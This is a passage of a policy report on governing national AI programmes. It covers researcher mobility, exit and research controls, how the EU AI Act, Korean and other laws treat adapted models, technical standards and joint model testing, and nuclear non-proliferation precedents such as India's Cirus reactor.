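About 57 percent of these researchers earned their first degree in China, compared with 13 percent in the United States. Ma and Yang report a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These net figures appear to compare where people studied with where they work now, so they combine many years of moves and are weak evidence about 2025 alone.

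Recent movement favours China. The share of Chinese-trained researchers who work in China rose from 57 percent in 2022 to 69 percent in 2025, which Ma and Yang attribute to a booming job market and tighter American visas. Researchers already in the United States have mostly stayed. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who were at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there and ten worked for Chinese employers. The bigger change is in new arrivals. Stanford HAI found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen 89 percent since 2017, and 80 percent in the latest year alone, so a year earlier it was still more than half its 2017 level.

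Middle powers differ widely in how well they keep and attract skilled people. South Korea keeps 77 percent of the top researchers it trains, and its technical university KAIST ranks third in the world for producing them. Europe keeps 60 percent. According to ThePrint, India had the largest net outflow of AI talent in Stanford HAI's data, more than double Canada's. Stanford HAI expects India to start gaining people, however. The UAE recruits abroad, and BCG (2026) counted nearly 194,000 highly skilled workers of all professions moving there. Foreign limits on hiring would therefore hurt the UAE's programme much more than South Korea's.

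### How many people a programme needs

Good system administrators can run a downloaded model if they learn the serving software and can keep the machines secure. Adapting a model also takes people who can prepare data, use a small cluster efficiently and test the result. In 2023 eight researchers at Stanford produced Alpaca, an early adaptation of Meta's Llama, for less than $600.

Training a model from scratch is much harder. A thousand or more chips have to work together for weeks, and some will fail. The loss may suddenly jump, and somebody has to decide whether to wait, go back to a saved copy or start again. The team must also choose the model's design and data mix before it can test either at full scale.

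| Work | Example | People named |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adapting a model | Alpaca (2023) | 8 authors |
| Training from nothing | Meta's first Llama (2023) | 14 authors |
| Training from nothing | Mistral 7B (2023) | 18 authors |
| A series of near-frontier models | DeepSeek's seven main papers (to April 2026) | 356 authors, of whom 31 worked on all seven |

The DeepSeek counts come from a June 2026 study by Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford. Author lists leave out some of the staff who build clusters and label data, and projects have grown since 2023, but the core team of a serious project would still fit in a classroom.

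Other governments can hardly use visa rules to deprive a country of thirty engineers, because thousands of suitable people work outside the United States and China. But a team of thirty can fall apart if a foreign company hires ten of them. Four of the fourteen Llama authors also co-wrote the Mistral 7B paper, which appeared in the same year, so Meta lost more than a quarter of that team to a French start-up within months.

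### Visas, classrooms and borders

Visa limits can backfire. The United States has restricted visas for some Chinese graduate students in science and engineering since 2020, and if Ma and Yang are right, this helped Chinese laboratories keep staff. Other countries have meanwhile recruited in the United States. *Meet the researchers leaving the US because of Trump's funding cuts* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes programmes in Canada, France, Belgium and Finland that offer steadier funding and academic freedom. These programmes cover all the sciences, and nobody has counted how many people have moved.

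American law also treats showing controlled technology to a foreign employee in the United States as an export to the employee's home country, called a "deemed export". The employer may need a licence even if the technology never leaves the country, as *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk* (Upadhyay, 2026) warns companies that hire AI specialists. Published information and most research intended for publication are exempt. The rule can therefore protect a company's secret training methods, but it can't stop a university from teaching AI, most of which is in open papers anyway.

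Nationality is an awkward basis for controls in AI research because many researchers move between countries. In the NeurIPS sample, 13 percent took their first degree in the United States and 34 percent work there, so at least six in ten of those working there took their first degree elsewhere. American officials have recognised the problem. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that their 2025 controls on model weights exempted permanent staff of companies based in favoured countries. But the order that made Anthropic switch off two models in June 2026 covered foreigners inside the United States.

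China has chosen to control whether its top AI staff can leave the country. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. By late September, the requirement also covered the spouses and children of some executives, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Ukrainian site InternetUA.

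A formal rule followed the first of these reports. China's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), in force since 15 September, lets ministries bar citizens from leaving if they have broken export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger the country's industrial or technological security. Song and Guan (2026), lawyers who advise companies on the rule, read it as requiring an actual violation, so a person's job or employer is not enough, and note that it sets no fixed length for the ban. The approvals Bloomberg described seem to depend on a person's position, which suggests that the practice is broader than the published rule. In AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, says outsiders will learn how Beijing uses the rule only from actual cases.

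Exit limits may slow the spread of Chinese methods to national programmes elsewhere, but they also make an agreement harder to check. Researchers who cannot travel meet fewer foreign colleagues, and a promise of asylum does little to help a whistleblower who cannot leave.

### Forbidding the research itself

The Scher draft would restrict research as well as training compute. Each party would have to ban work that advances frontier capabilities and work that would help developers evade inspectors, such as methods for training one model across scattered sites. Scher and colleagues intend the ban to be narrow. A ministry could keep adapting old models with known techniques, but a Korean team that invented a better way to train a model from scratch might be breaking the law.

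Scher has since listed 28 ways to verify such a ban or support compliance with it. Inspectors could interview researchers while an official from the researcher's own country oversees the conversation. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its inspectors a right to interview staff. Laboratories could submit research plans for review before starting work, and papers before publishing them. Five or more employees from different divisions could regularly sign statements that no banned work is under way. Police could run sting operations that offer jobs in fake secret projects. In the United States, review before publication would raise the same free-speech questions as licensing the release of weights.

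The number of people involved is manageable. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of how many researchers matter, though the figure ranges from thousands to tens of millions depending on who is counted. If there are 30,000 researchers, a team of 75 interviewers working 200 days a year could interview each of them for half a day annually. Interviewing undeclared researchers is harder, and a government hiding a project would coach its staff.

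Scher guesses that a ban would cut effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, and calls the figure speculative. Out of 30,000 researchers, that would leave the equivalent of 300 to 3,000 people, at least ten times DeepSeek's constant core. They would be scattered and would lack the chips for the large experiments needed to test many ideas properly. A single government that gathered a few dozen of them and gave them a cluster would be a more serious worry than all the others working alone.

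### Can know-how be lost?

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, makes the best-known case that skilled people are a point of control. It draws on interviews with nuclear weapons designers, who depended on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people cannot fully write down and usually learn by working beside someone who has it. The designers' computer programs never captured everything about an explosion, so they had to judge how far they could depart from a tested design. They developed that judgement over years and corrected it through nuclear tests. If designing and testing stopped for long enough, the last experienced designers would retire, and a state that wanted new weapons would have to reinvent much of the craft.

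The early history gives this some support. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviets did not test a bomb until 1949. Britain had sent scientists to the American bomb project but did not test a weapon until 1952. But both countries also had to produce plutonium, which takes years whatever the designers know. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that documents alone would not be enough, not that reinvention would be impossible.

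Training large models involves tacit knowledge too. Scher notes that engineers report many ideas working in small experiments but failing in large ones, so people learn to judge what will scale by running large training jobs. The step from Llama to Mistral is consistent with this, because Mistral's founders had trained large models before.

DeepSeek is evidence that control over skilled people gives limited leverage. Of the 271 DeepSeek researchers whose careers Johnston and Zegart could trace, 145 had never held a post outside China. The core team included people with foreign experience, and the 80 researchers with an American affiliation were the most cited group. But a strong domestic community, reading open papers and running its own experiments, could evidently pass on most of the skills needed to train models on its own. Feedback is also quicker than in weapons design, because a team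 that loses time and money on a failed training run can try again the next month.

A long halt would still erode the knowledge of how to train frontier models. Scher and colleagues think the halt they propose might last decades, by which time most people who had trained a frontier model would have retired, though the models would still exist.

### Expertise that can be downloaded

AI systems weaken the argument further because they have some of the skills, which are then not lost when people retire. The evidence from 2026 is strongest for programming and hacking, where Kimi K3 once completed a full network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. A government short of engineers can therefore download some of the skill it lacks, though for now it gets more from a foreign company's closed model.

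Research judgement is harder to replace. Scher wrote in 2026 that the leading companies were working to automate their engineers' and researchers' jobs, but that humans remained important to the process. He expects that to change substantially within several years, and thinks AI systems might be doing most or even all AI research by the time any agreement took effect. The number of skilled people in a country would then matter much less than its models and chips.

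A copied model is much easier to hide from inspectors than a team of researchers, particularly if the model is small enough to run on ordinary computers. Scher's list therefore includes keeping models that can do AI research from spreading, which would require a rule on releases. But inspectors could read everything an AI system did on a declared cluster without the objections that such surveillance of people would raise.

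### Paying scientists to stay

Governments have made one large-scale attempt to manage skilled people as a proliferation risk. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, inflation destroyed the value of tens of thousands of weapons scientists' salaries, and Western governments feared that Iran, Iraq or North Korea would hire them. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to found the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which began making grants in 1994. A sister centre opened in Kyiv soon afterwards. Scientists proposed civilian projects, and the centres paid them directly.

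By the early 2010s the Moscow centre had committed roughly $850 million to about 2,700 projects with more than 70,000 participants. That is about $12,000 per participant over nearly two decades, including equipment.

The best evidence that the grants worked comes from Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber, who surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists for *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005). About a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran, and those who had received Western grants were less likely to say so. The survey measured intentions, and the scientists who won grants may have differed from the rest in other ways.

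The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2001 that the centres could check the work they paid for but did not track what scientists did with the rest of their time. In 2007 it reviewed projects in a similar Energy Department programme and found that more than half of the roughly 6,450 scientists involved had not claimed any weapons experience. Russia, by then richer and warier of foreign involvement in its institutes, announced in 2010 that it would leave the Moscow centre, which moved to Kazakhstan.

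Copying this scheme would achieve little today, because AI researchers are not short of work. Paying 10,000 of them an assumed $500,000 a year to do something else would cost $5 billion annually. If frontier training were halted, thousands of specialists would immediately lose the work they were best at, and any government outside the agreement could offer to hire them. Members could pay them to test models, build inspection tools or study how to make AI safe, and place some of that work in middle powers.

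### What researchers can be asked to promise

Control over skilled people helps mostly by slowing ambitious programmes that depend on foreign staff, or by bringing in information that cannot be obtained from the machines themselves. It does almost nothing to stop a ministry from running a downloaded model with three engineers. A government also cannot take back what an employee has learned, as the Netherlands discovered after A. Q. Khan took centrifuge secrets home to Pakistan.

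Researchers can also restrain one another. In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to hold off on certain gene-splicing experiments, and after a conference at Asilomar, California, the following year, the US National Institutes of Health wrote safety rules for the laboratories it funded. AI researchers also meet at conferences such as NeurIPS, which accepted 5,823 papers in 2025 and has asked authors since 2020 to consider the harm their work might do. A conference can reject a paper, but it can't restrain a laboratory that keeps its results secret.

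The biologists' restraint lasted partly because the agency that funded much of the research enforced it. A government that funds a national AI programme could also enforce restraint by writing the same professional duties into every grant, along with a right to refuse dangerous work and report it abroad, if it were willing to give its own employees that protection.

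## Can national laws and shared standards bind separately built systems?

A duty written into a research grant binds only the people who accept the money, but national laws apply to anyone who builds, adapts or supplies AI in a country, including foreigners. An international agreement would probably have to work through such laws, because a treaty binds governments, which must then bind their developers. Under the European Union's AI Act, the most developed of these laws, a government that adapts someone else's model takes on very few duties.

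### Who answers for an adapted model

The Act has separate rules for AI systems (finished products, such as a program that checks benefit claims) and for the general-purpose models inside them. A developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market under its own name is the model's provider, wherever the developer is based. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a public authority can be a provider, and uploading a model to a public site for download counts as putting it on the market. Abu Dhabi's K2 Horizon and South Korea's A.X K1 therefore appear to fall under European law. However, the definition also mentions "commercial activity", and a state institute that gives its model away might argue that it isn't engaged in any.

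The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the duties of providers of general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. A provider must document how it built and tested the model, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can produce language, or images or video from text. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

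The Act does not specify when somebody who modifies a model becomes its provider. In the Commission's view this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the guidelines ask whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Fine-tuning and pretraining both take about six operations per weight per token, so the number of weights cancels out:

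6 × *W* × *T*(new) > ⅓ × 6 × *W* × *T*(original), or *T*(new) > ⅓ *T*(original).

An organization that modifies a model by training once on its own text becomes a provider when that text is more than a third as long as the text the original developer used. For Llama 3.1-405B, the threshold would be 5.2 trillion tokens, about 520 times the ten billion tokens a ministry might have.

If the modifier neither knows nor can estimate the original compute, the Commission substitutes a fixed number. The table applies each version of the test to the earlier example of a ministry that used about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP to adapt a model with 70 billion weights.

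| What the ministry knows about the original | Line for becoming a provider | How far below the line it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (15 trillion tokens) | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 500 times |
| Compute unknown, model has systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 800 times |
| Compute unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² | 8 times |

A ministry could cross the lowest threshold by training on its text eight times. That threshold should rarely apply, because developers usually publish enough detail to estimate the original model's training compute. The Commission expects few modifiers to qualify today and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. A modifier that qualifies has to document only its own changes and new data, unless the original model has systemic risk, in which case the modifier also takes on the heavier duties.

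Removing a model's safeguards takes very little compute, which is a problem for a safety agreement. Someone could do this, or train the model on a collection of hacking manuals, while staying far below the one-third compute threshold. The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that such a change significantly raised the systemic risk. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

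The rule for finished systems depends instead on their use. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank on regulation, explains that anyone who modifies a system so that it becomes high-risk may become its new provider. The Act's high-risk uses include decisions on welfare, employment and policing, so a ministry that adapted a general chatbot to decide benefit claims would probably become the provider, however much compute it had used. Amendments passed in July 2026, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, require the original provider to hand over documentation, disclose known failures and allow access for testing. The original provider owes none of this if it has clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, so a foreign supplier can avoid having to help the ministry by putting that statement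 in its terms.

The amended Act also requires a written agreement between the builder of a high-risk system and the supplier of any model inside it. Suppliers of free open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. It is hard to see how the rule would work for a ministry that downloaded Qwen from Hugging Face and has had no contact with Alibaba.

### Which models the thresholds catch

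A national programme that trains its model from scratch falls more clearly within the law's reach, but few national models would face the heavier duties. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, sets a compute threshold ten times as high as Europe's. The compute figures below are the estimates from earlier sections.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Under the EU Act | Under South Korea's act |
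| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest first-version SEA-LION | 4 × 10²² | Probably not general-purpose | Below the threshold |
| A.X K1 | 2 × 10²⁴ | Basic duties | Below the threshold |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Basic duties | Below the threshold |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Presumed systemic risk | Below the threshold |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Presumed systemic risk | Safety duties |

Even Kimi K2.5 falls below the line above which European rules presume systemic risk. The Commission can still designate a model below that line, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The Korean threshold would miss most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026.

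The European threshold has also drawn the opposite criticism, that it covers too many models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that dozens of models would soon pass 10²⁵, and that the Commission had not committed to an update although experts and EU governments had urged one. Both criticisms can be right, because raising the threshold would spare weaker models but miss even more of the efficient ones.

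The EU AI Act partly exempts developers who publish their model weights. They need not keep the technical documentation or appoint a representative in the EU, but they must still provide the copyright policy and the data summary. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, and the Commission's guidelines also exclude models whose licences ban commercial use or require extra permission above a certain number of users. Some national projects attach conditions of this kind, and Meta's Llama licence has a user limit. The Commission accepts narrow restrictions on uses that endanger public safety, if the restrictions are proportionate and treat everyone alike. An international agreement could therefore include a common safety clause that national programmes add to their licences while keeping the exemption, though licences have so far been hard to enforce.

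### What applies now

The July 2026 amendments postponed much of the Act. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) and a Commission press release, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), give the present dates:

| Date | What starts |
| --- | --- |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement against those providers, including fines; rules on labelling chatbots and deepfakes |
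| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or child abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as welfare and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

The European Commission can now test models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November the Commission was also asking OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. These powers work best on companies with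 European customers. A state institute in Abu Dhabi or Seoul that gives its model away has little turnover to fine and no European sales to lose.

The EU is also short of staff to enforce the act. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026), which could mean only one or two for each model above the threshold. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that by March, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of a contact point for market surveillance. The signatories of an open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) object that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. The AI Office has opened a confidential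 channel for people who work with AI providers to report violations, which may give it information that its evaluators could not find.

### Laws outside Europe

South Korea's law is lighter. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that operators of AI trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP may have to manage risks throughout the system's life and report the results to the science ministry. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* adds that the draft rules combine this threshold with other risk-based criteria. A.X K1 was trained with about one-fiftieth of that compute, so the ministry is paying for national models that its own safety rules would mostly not cover. According to ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, "developer" includes some people who modify a model as well as those who create one.

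The Korean act also covers foreign systems that affect Korean users. A foreign company needs a local representative if it has annual revenue of about $660 million, AI revenue of about $6.6 million or a million daily users in the country, according to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that these thresholds exempt all but the largest technology companies and calls the law "largely an empty shell". The AI revenue threshold looks low enough to include a mid-sized start-up, so that part of the criticism seems overstated. The criticism is stronger on penalties, since the largest fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000.

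Japan's AI promotion act of 2025 sets no compute threshold and has no fines. The government can investigate harmful uses, give guidance and ask companies to cooperate. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, sorts systems by risk, as Europe's does, and requires foreign suppliers of high-risk systems to have a contact point in the country. In November 2025, India decided it did not need a separate AI law for the time being and issued voluntary guidelines.

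| Jurisdiction | Compute threshold | Foreign developers | Defence and security |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Union | 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP | Covered if the model reaches the EU market | Exempt if the use is exclusively military, defence or national security |
| South Korea | 10²⁶ FLOP | Covered if Korean users are affected | Exempt if the use is solely defence or national security |
| Japan | None | Expected to cooperate | Few binding duties to be exempt from |
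| Vietnam | None | Covered when active in Vietnam | Exempt if the use is solely defence, security or state encryption |
| India | None | General law only | No separate AI law |

A developer could comply with Korean law while building a model that Europe presumes dangerous, and with Japanese law while building almost any model. These differences would matter most if a national programme caught up with the best open models, because the law of the developer's own country would then be the only one with real power over the developer.

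### Where the law stops

The exemptions for defence and security cover the systems that other governments would most like an agreement to limit. For example, the European, Korean and Vietnamese laws do not apply to an intelligence agency that fine-tunes a downloaded model to find security holes in foreign networks. The July 2026 amendments to the European law changed its article on scope but kept the defence exemption. The Council of Europe's convention has similar exemptions.

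The exemption depends on exclusive use, so the Act still covers a tax office's use of a general model that an army also runs. The Act also applies if a military system later moves into civilian service, or if publishing a model's weights brings in ordinary users. But these laws don't limit what an agency can do with a model it keeps secret. Those limits would have to come from an international text written for that purpose and accepted by the agency's government. The understanding with Beijing that Washington announced in November, on human involvement in military decisions, is a first attempt.

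### Standards and the delay in Europe

Laws usually set broad duties, such as managing risk, and leave the detail to technical standards. The best-known international standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It describes how an organisation should assign responsibility for its AI work, assess risks and effects on people, keep records, and have managers review and correct problems. An independent auditor can certify that an organisation meets the standard, but neither governments nor companies are required to adopt it.

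In the EU, a standard can have legal effect. If the Commission accepts that a European standard reflects the law and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the law. According to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, companies can use such "harmonised" standards to show compliance and gain access to the EU market.

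The standards are late. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private standards bodies, to write them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then a second one, which European Parliament Research dates to August 2025 and the Council of the EU to August 2026. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) agreed on exceptional measures, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and aimed to deliver the standards by the end of 2026. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), the Commission announced the first listing, of the quality-management standard EN 18286, on 19 October 2026, 41 months after its request. Lawmakers had meanwhile postponed the high-risk rules, partly because companies had no standards to follow.

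The Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. It relies instead on a Code of Practice, finished in July 2025. Under the code's safety chapter, developers of the most capable models should define unacceptable levels of risk, test for them and report the results. Signing is voluntary and gives no presumption of compliance, but it is the simplest way for a provider to show the Commission that it is meeting its duties. Mistral and OpenAI signed, Meta refused, and the first list of signatories included no Chinese developer. The code therefore covers Mistral, the most likely French publisher of a strong open model in the future, but not the developers of Qwen, Kimi and GLM, models that national programmes increasingly build on or could build on.

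### Testing together

Governments can also work toward common standards through the network of national AI institutes. Ten members founded it in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, India and the UAE are not members, although India has the most sovereign-AI projects and the UAE is one of the two biggest spenders.

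The network has run three joint tests. In November 2024 its members tried out common methods on Llama 3.1-405B. The next exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom, tested how well two open-weight models follow safety rules in ten languages, including Malay, Kiswahili and Telugu, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Both the safeguards and the automated graders that scored the answers worked better in some languages than in others. National programmes exist largely to serve languages other than English, so their users may learn little from a safety score measured in English.

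The third test, in July 2025, was of agents, models that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. It covered fraud, hacking and leaks of sensitive information (*Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). The participants concentrated on how to run such tests consistently and did not try to rank the models. Open weights help with consistency because each institute can run an identical copy on its own machines, whereas a hosted model might change between one institute's test and the next.

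In December 2025 the members renamed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) reported that Britain became the network's coordinator. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names that year. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the change as a new focus on the science of evaluation. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, said CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

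With this narrower purpose, the network will not tell a government that a model is too dangerous to release. But the United States, which rejects global control of AI, has stayed in, and governments that disagree about acceptable risk can still agree on how to measure a model's hacking skill. Members have also worked fairly quickly, publishing a shared guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), seven months after they discussed automated testing in San Diego in December 2025.

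### Reasons to follow a standard nobody enforces

Exporters follow foreign standards to reach foreign customers. A Korean company that wants to sell a hiring tool in Europe will find it cheaper to meet a harmonised standard than to persuade regulators some other way. Trade law also pushes governments towards shared standards, because members of the World Trade Organization have agreed to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. A country that writes very different AI rules may therefore have to justify them. Market access is a weak incentive for programmes that serve only their own public administration, as many national language models do.

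Procurement works better for those programmes because the government pays for them. A ministry needs no new law to refuse to buy or fund a model until the developer shows that it meets a standard. Since 2014, Britain has required suppliers for many government contracts to hold Cyber Essentials, a basic computer security certificate. A group of European public buyers supported by the Commission has published model contract clauses for AI, which a town or ministry can copy into its tenders. South Korea's science ministry could require an independent test of a model's hacking skill as a condition of the next round of its national-model programme. Access to a publicly funded cluster, such as India's or one of the planned European gigafactories, could carry the same condition.

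Purchasing conditions can also cover AI systems that the law exempts. A defence ministry that is outside the AI Act still signs contracts, and it has its own reasons to want a model that others have tested. But the buyer sets these conditions and can drop them when it is in a hurry. Governments could agree to publish their purchasing conditions for AI, so that others would notice if one of them dropped any.

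Insurers can also reward organisations that meet a standard. Small British organisations that get the Cyber Essentials certificate receive cyber insurance with it, and the government reports that organisations with the scheme's protections make 92 percent fewer claims. Careful organisations are more likely to seek the certificate, so the scheme accounts for only part of the difference. Because governments usually bear their own losses, insurers would mainly influence the companies that build services on a national model.

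A shared standard also saves governments from repeating each other's work. About 30 countries belong to the Common Criteria arrangement, under which they accept one another's security certificates for products such as firewalls and smart cards. Under a similar arrangement for AI, Singapore's institute could test SEA-LION once and other members would accept the result. Common Criteria members accept each other's certificates only up to a fairly modest level of assurance and do the most sensitive checks themselves. Governments would probably do the same with tests for dangerous capabilities, where a mistake would do the most harm.

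### Three weaknesses

Companies have a lot of influence over standards, since they employ most of the experts and can pay them to attend meetings. In July 2025 a complainant told the European Ombudsman that big technology companies dominated the committee writing the EU's AI standards, and that the public could not see its membership or minutes. The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the case record published with the European Commission's reply (2026). Two days later the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) still called for more openness. CEN and CENELEC have set up a group to help other interests take part. A safety agreement could avoid much of the problem by taking its tests from the public institutes, which don't sell models, though some are part of ministries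 that promote national AI.

Standards also tend to certify how an organisation works and provide little information about what its model can do. ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 both do this. Anthropic obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, and by late 2026 it was answering the Commission's questions about safety incidents. The certificate was never meant to rule out such incidents, so a government would be mistaken to treat it as proof that a model is safe. Process standards have one advantage for national programmes, which often change their base model every year. An organisation's certificate stays valid when the model changes, while a capability test covers one set of weights and goes out of date with the next round of fine-tuning. An agreement would need both process standards and capability tests.

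The hardest risk to address is that standards will split into rival blocs. The European committee wrote its own quality-management standard for the AI Act instead of relying on ISO/IEC 42001. The institutes' network does not include China, which has launched its own AI cooperation organisation. A middle power that sells to both sides may have to certify everything twice. One way to limit this duplication is to map standards onto each other, as Singapore and NIST did for Singapore's AI Verify framework and the American one, so that a company can reuse most of its evidence. Mapping works when two standards have similar requirements, but not when one side tests for hacking skill and the other for political content.

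China and the United States both take part in the ISO and IEC committee that produced ISO/IEC 42001, and some subjects, such as how to count training compute, are uncontroversial enough for them to agree on. The European Commission's guidelines allow two methods, one based on the number and speed of the chips and one based on the size of the model and its training data, which can give different results. Rules in Europe and South Korea and China's draft export catalogue all rely on such a count. A common counting rule would not commit any of these governments to a limit, but a treaty with a training threshold would need such a rule to determine whether a national programme had crossed it.

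## What happened when other dual-use technologies went national?

A treaty that counted training compute would resemble the nuclear treaties, in which inspectors count kilograms of uranium and plutonium. Nuclear technology is dual-use (it has both civilian and military applications), and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, tries to let nuclear power spread without nuclear weapons. States without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their civilian plants. In return, they may buy and develop peaceful nuclear technology, and the five states that had already tested a weapon promise to work towards disarmament.

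### What nuclear inspectors count

Inspectors work mainly by bookkeeping. They take the nuclear material in a plant at the start of a period, add what arrived, and subtract what left and what is still there:

missing material = start + arrivals − departures − end.

IAEA inspectors use cameras and seals to monitor nuclear material between visits. Accounting for the material works well at a power reactor, where inspectors can count the large fuel assemblies, but less well at a plant that dissolves spent fuel to extract the plutonium. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to extract about eight tonnes a year, so a measurement error of one percent would be 80 kilograms, or enough for ten bombs.

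Inspectors could count AI chips much as they count nuclear fuel assemblies, but an inventory of model weights would never reveal copying, because a copy leaves the original in place.

Bookkeeping also misses sites that a government never declares. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) describes how Iraq acquired uranium enrichment technology largely unnoticed after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981. Iraq was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the Gulf War of 1990–91 led to its programme being dismantled. The IAEA responded with a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol of 1997, which lets inspectors visit undeclared sites and take environmental samples in states that accept it.

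Governments accepted all this partly because they feared nuclear war. Finke cites President Kennedy's estimate that the Cuban missile crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of leading to nuclear war, and assumes that a government ready to sign an AI treaty would take the dangers of AI as seriously. Inspections also had advantages for the country being inspected. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) found archival evidence that West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage, but also saw that inspections could show the Soviet Union that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, which gave it less reason to attack. A government with a national AI programme and a nervous neighbour might reason the same way.

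### India and its suppliers

India took the technology without accepting the inspections. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply a research reactor, Cirus, and the United States sold India the heavy water to run it. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes, but the contracts did not provide for international inspections. Cirus started up in 1960, and India built a plant to extract plutonium from its spent fuel. India then refused to join the NPT, objecting that the treaty let five states keep their weapons. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from Cirus and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion.

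Canada cut off nuclear cooperation. In 1975 seven supplier governments, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meetings in London that produced the Nuclear Suppliers Group. This is a supplier regime, in which states that sell a sensitive technology agree on common conditions of sale. From 1978 American law allowed nuclear exports only to countries that accepted inspections at all their nuclear sites, including those built without American help. The group adopted the same rule in 1992. An AI equivalent would be to sell chips only to governments that opened every cluster to inspectors, including clusters of Chinese processors.

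The 1978 law conflicted with a 1963 agreement in which the United States promised to supply enriched uranium for thirty years to two reactors that General Electric built at Tarapur, near Mumbai. India would not open its other nuclear sites to inspection, so the law required the shipments to stop. President Carter approved more fuel in 1980. The House of Representatives voted against the sale, but the Senate upheld it by two votes. In 1982 the two governments agreed that France would take over the supply, and China and Russia later sold fuel for the reactors too. The United States lost its leverage over Tarapur once another supplier was willing to sell.

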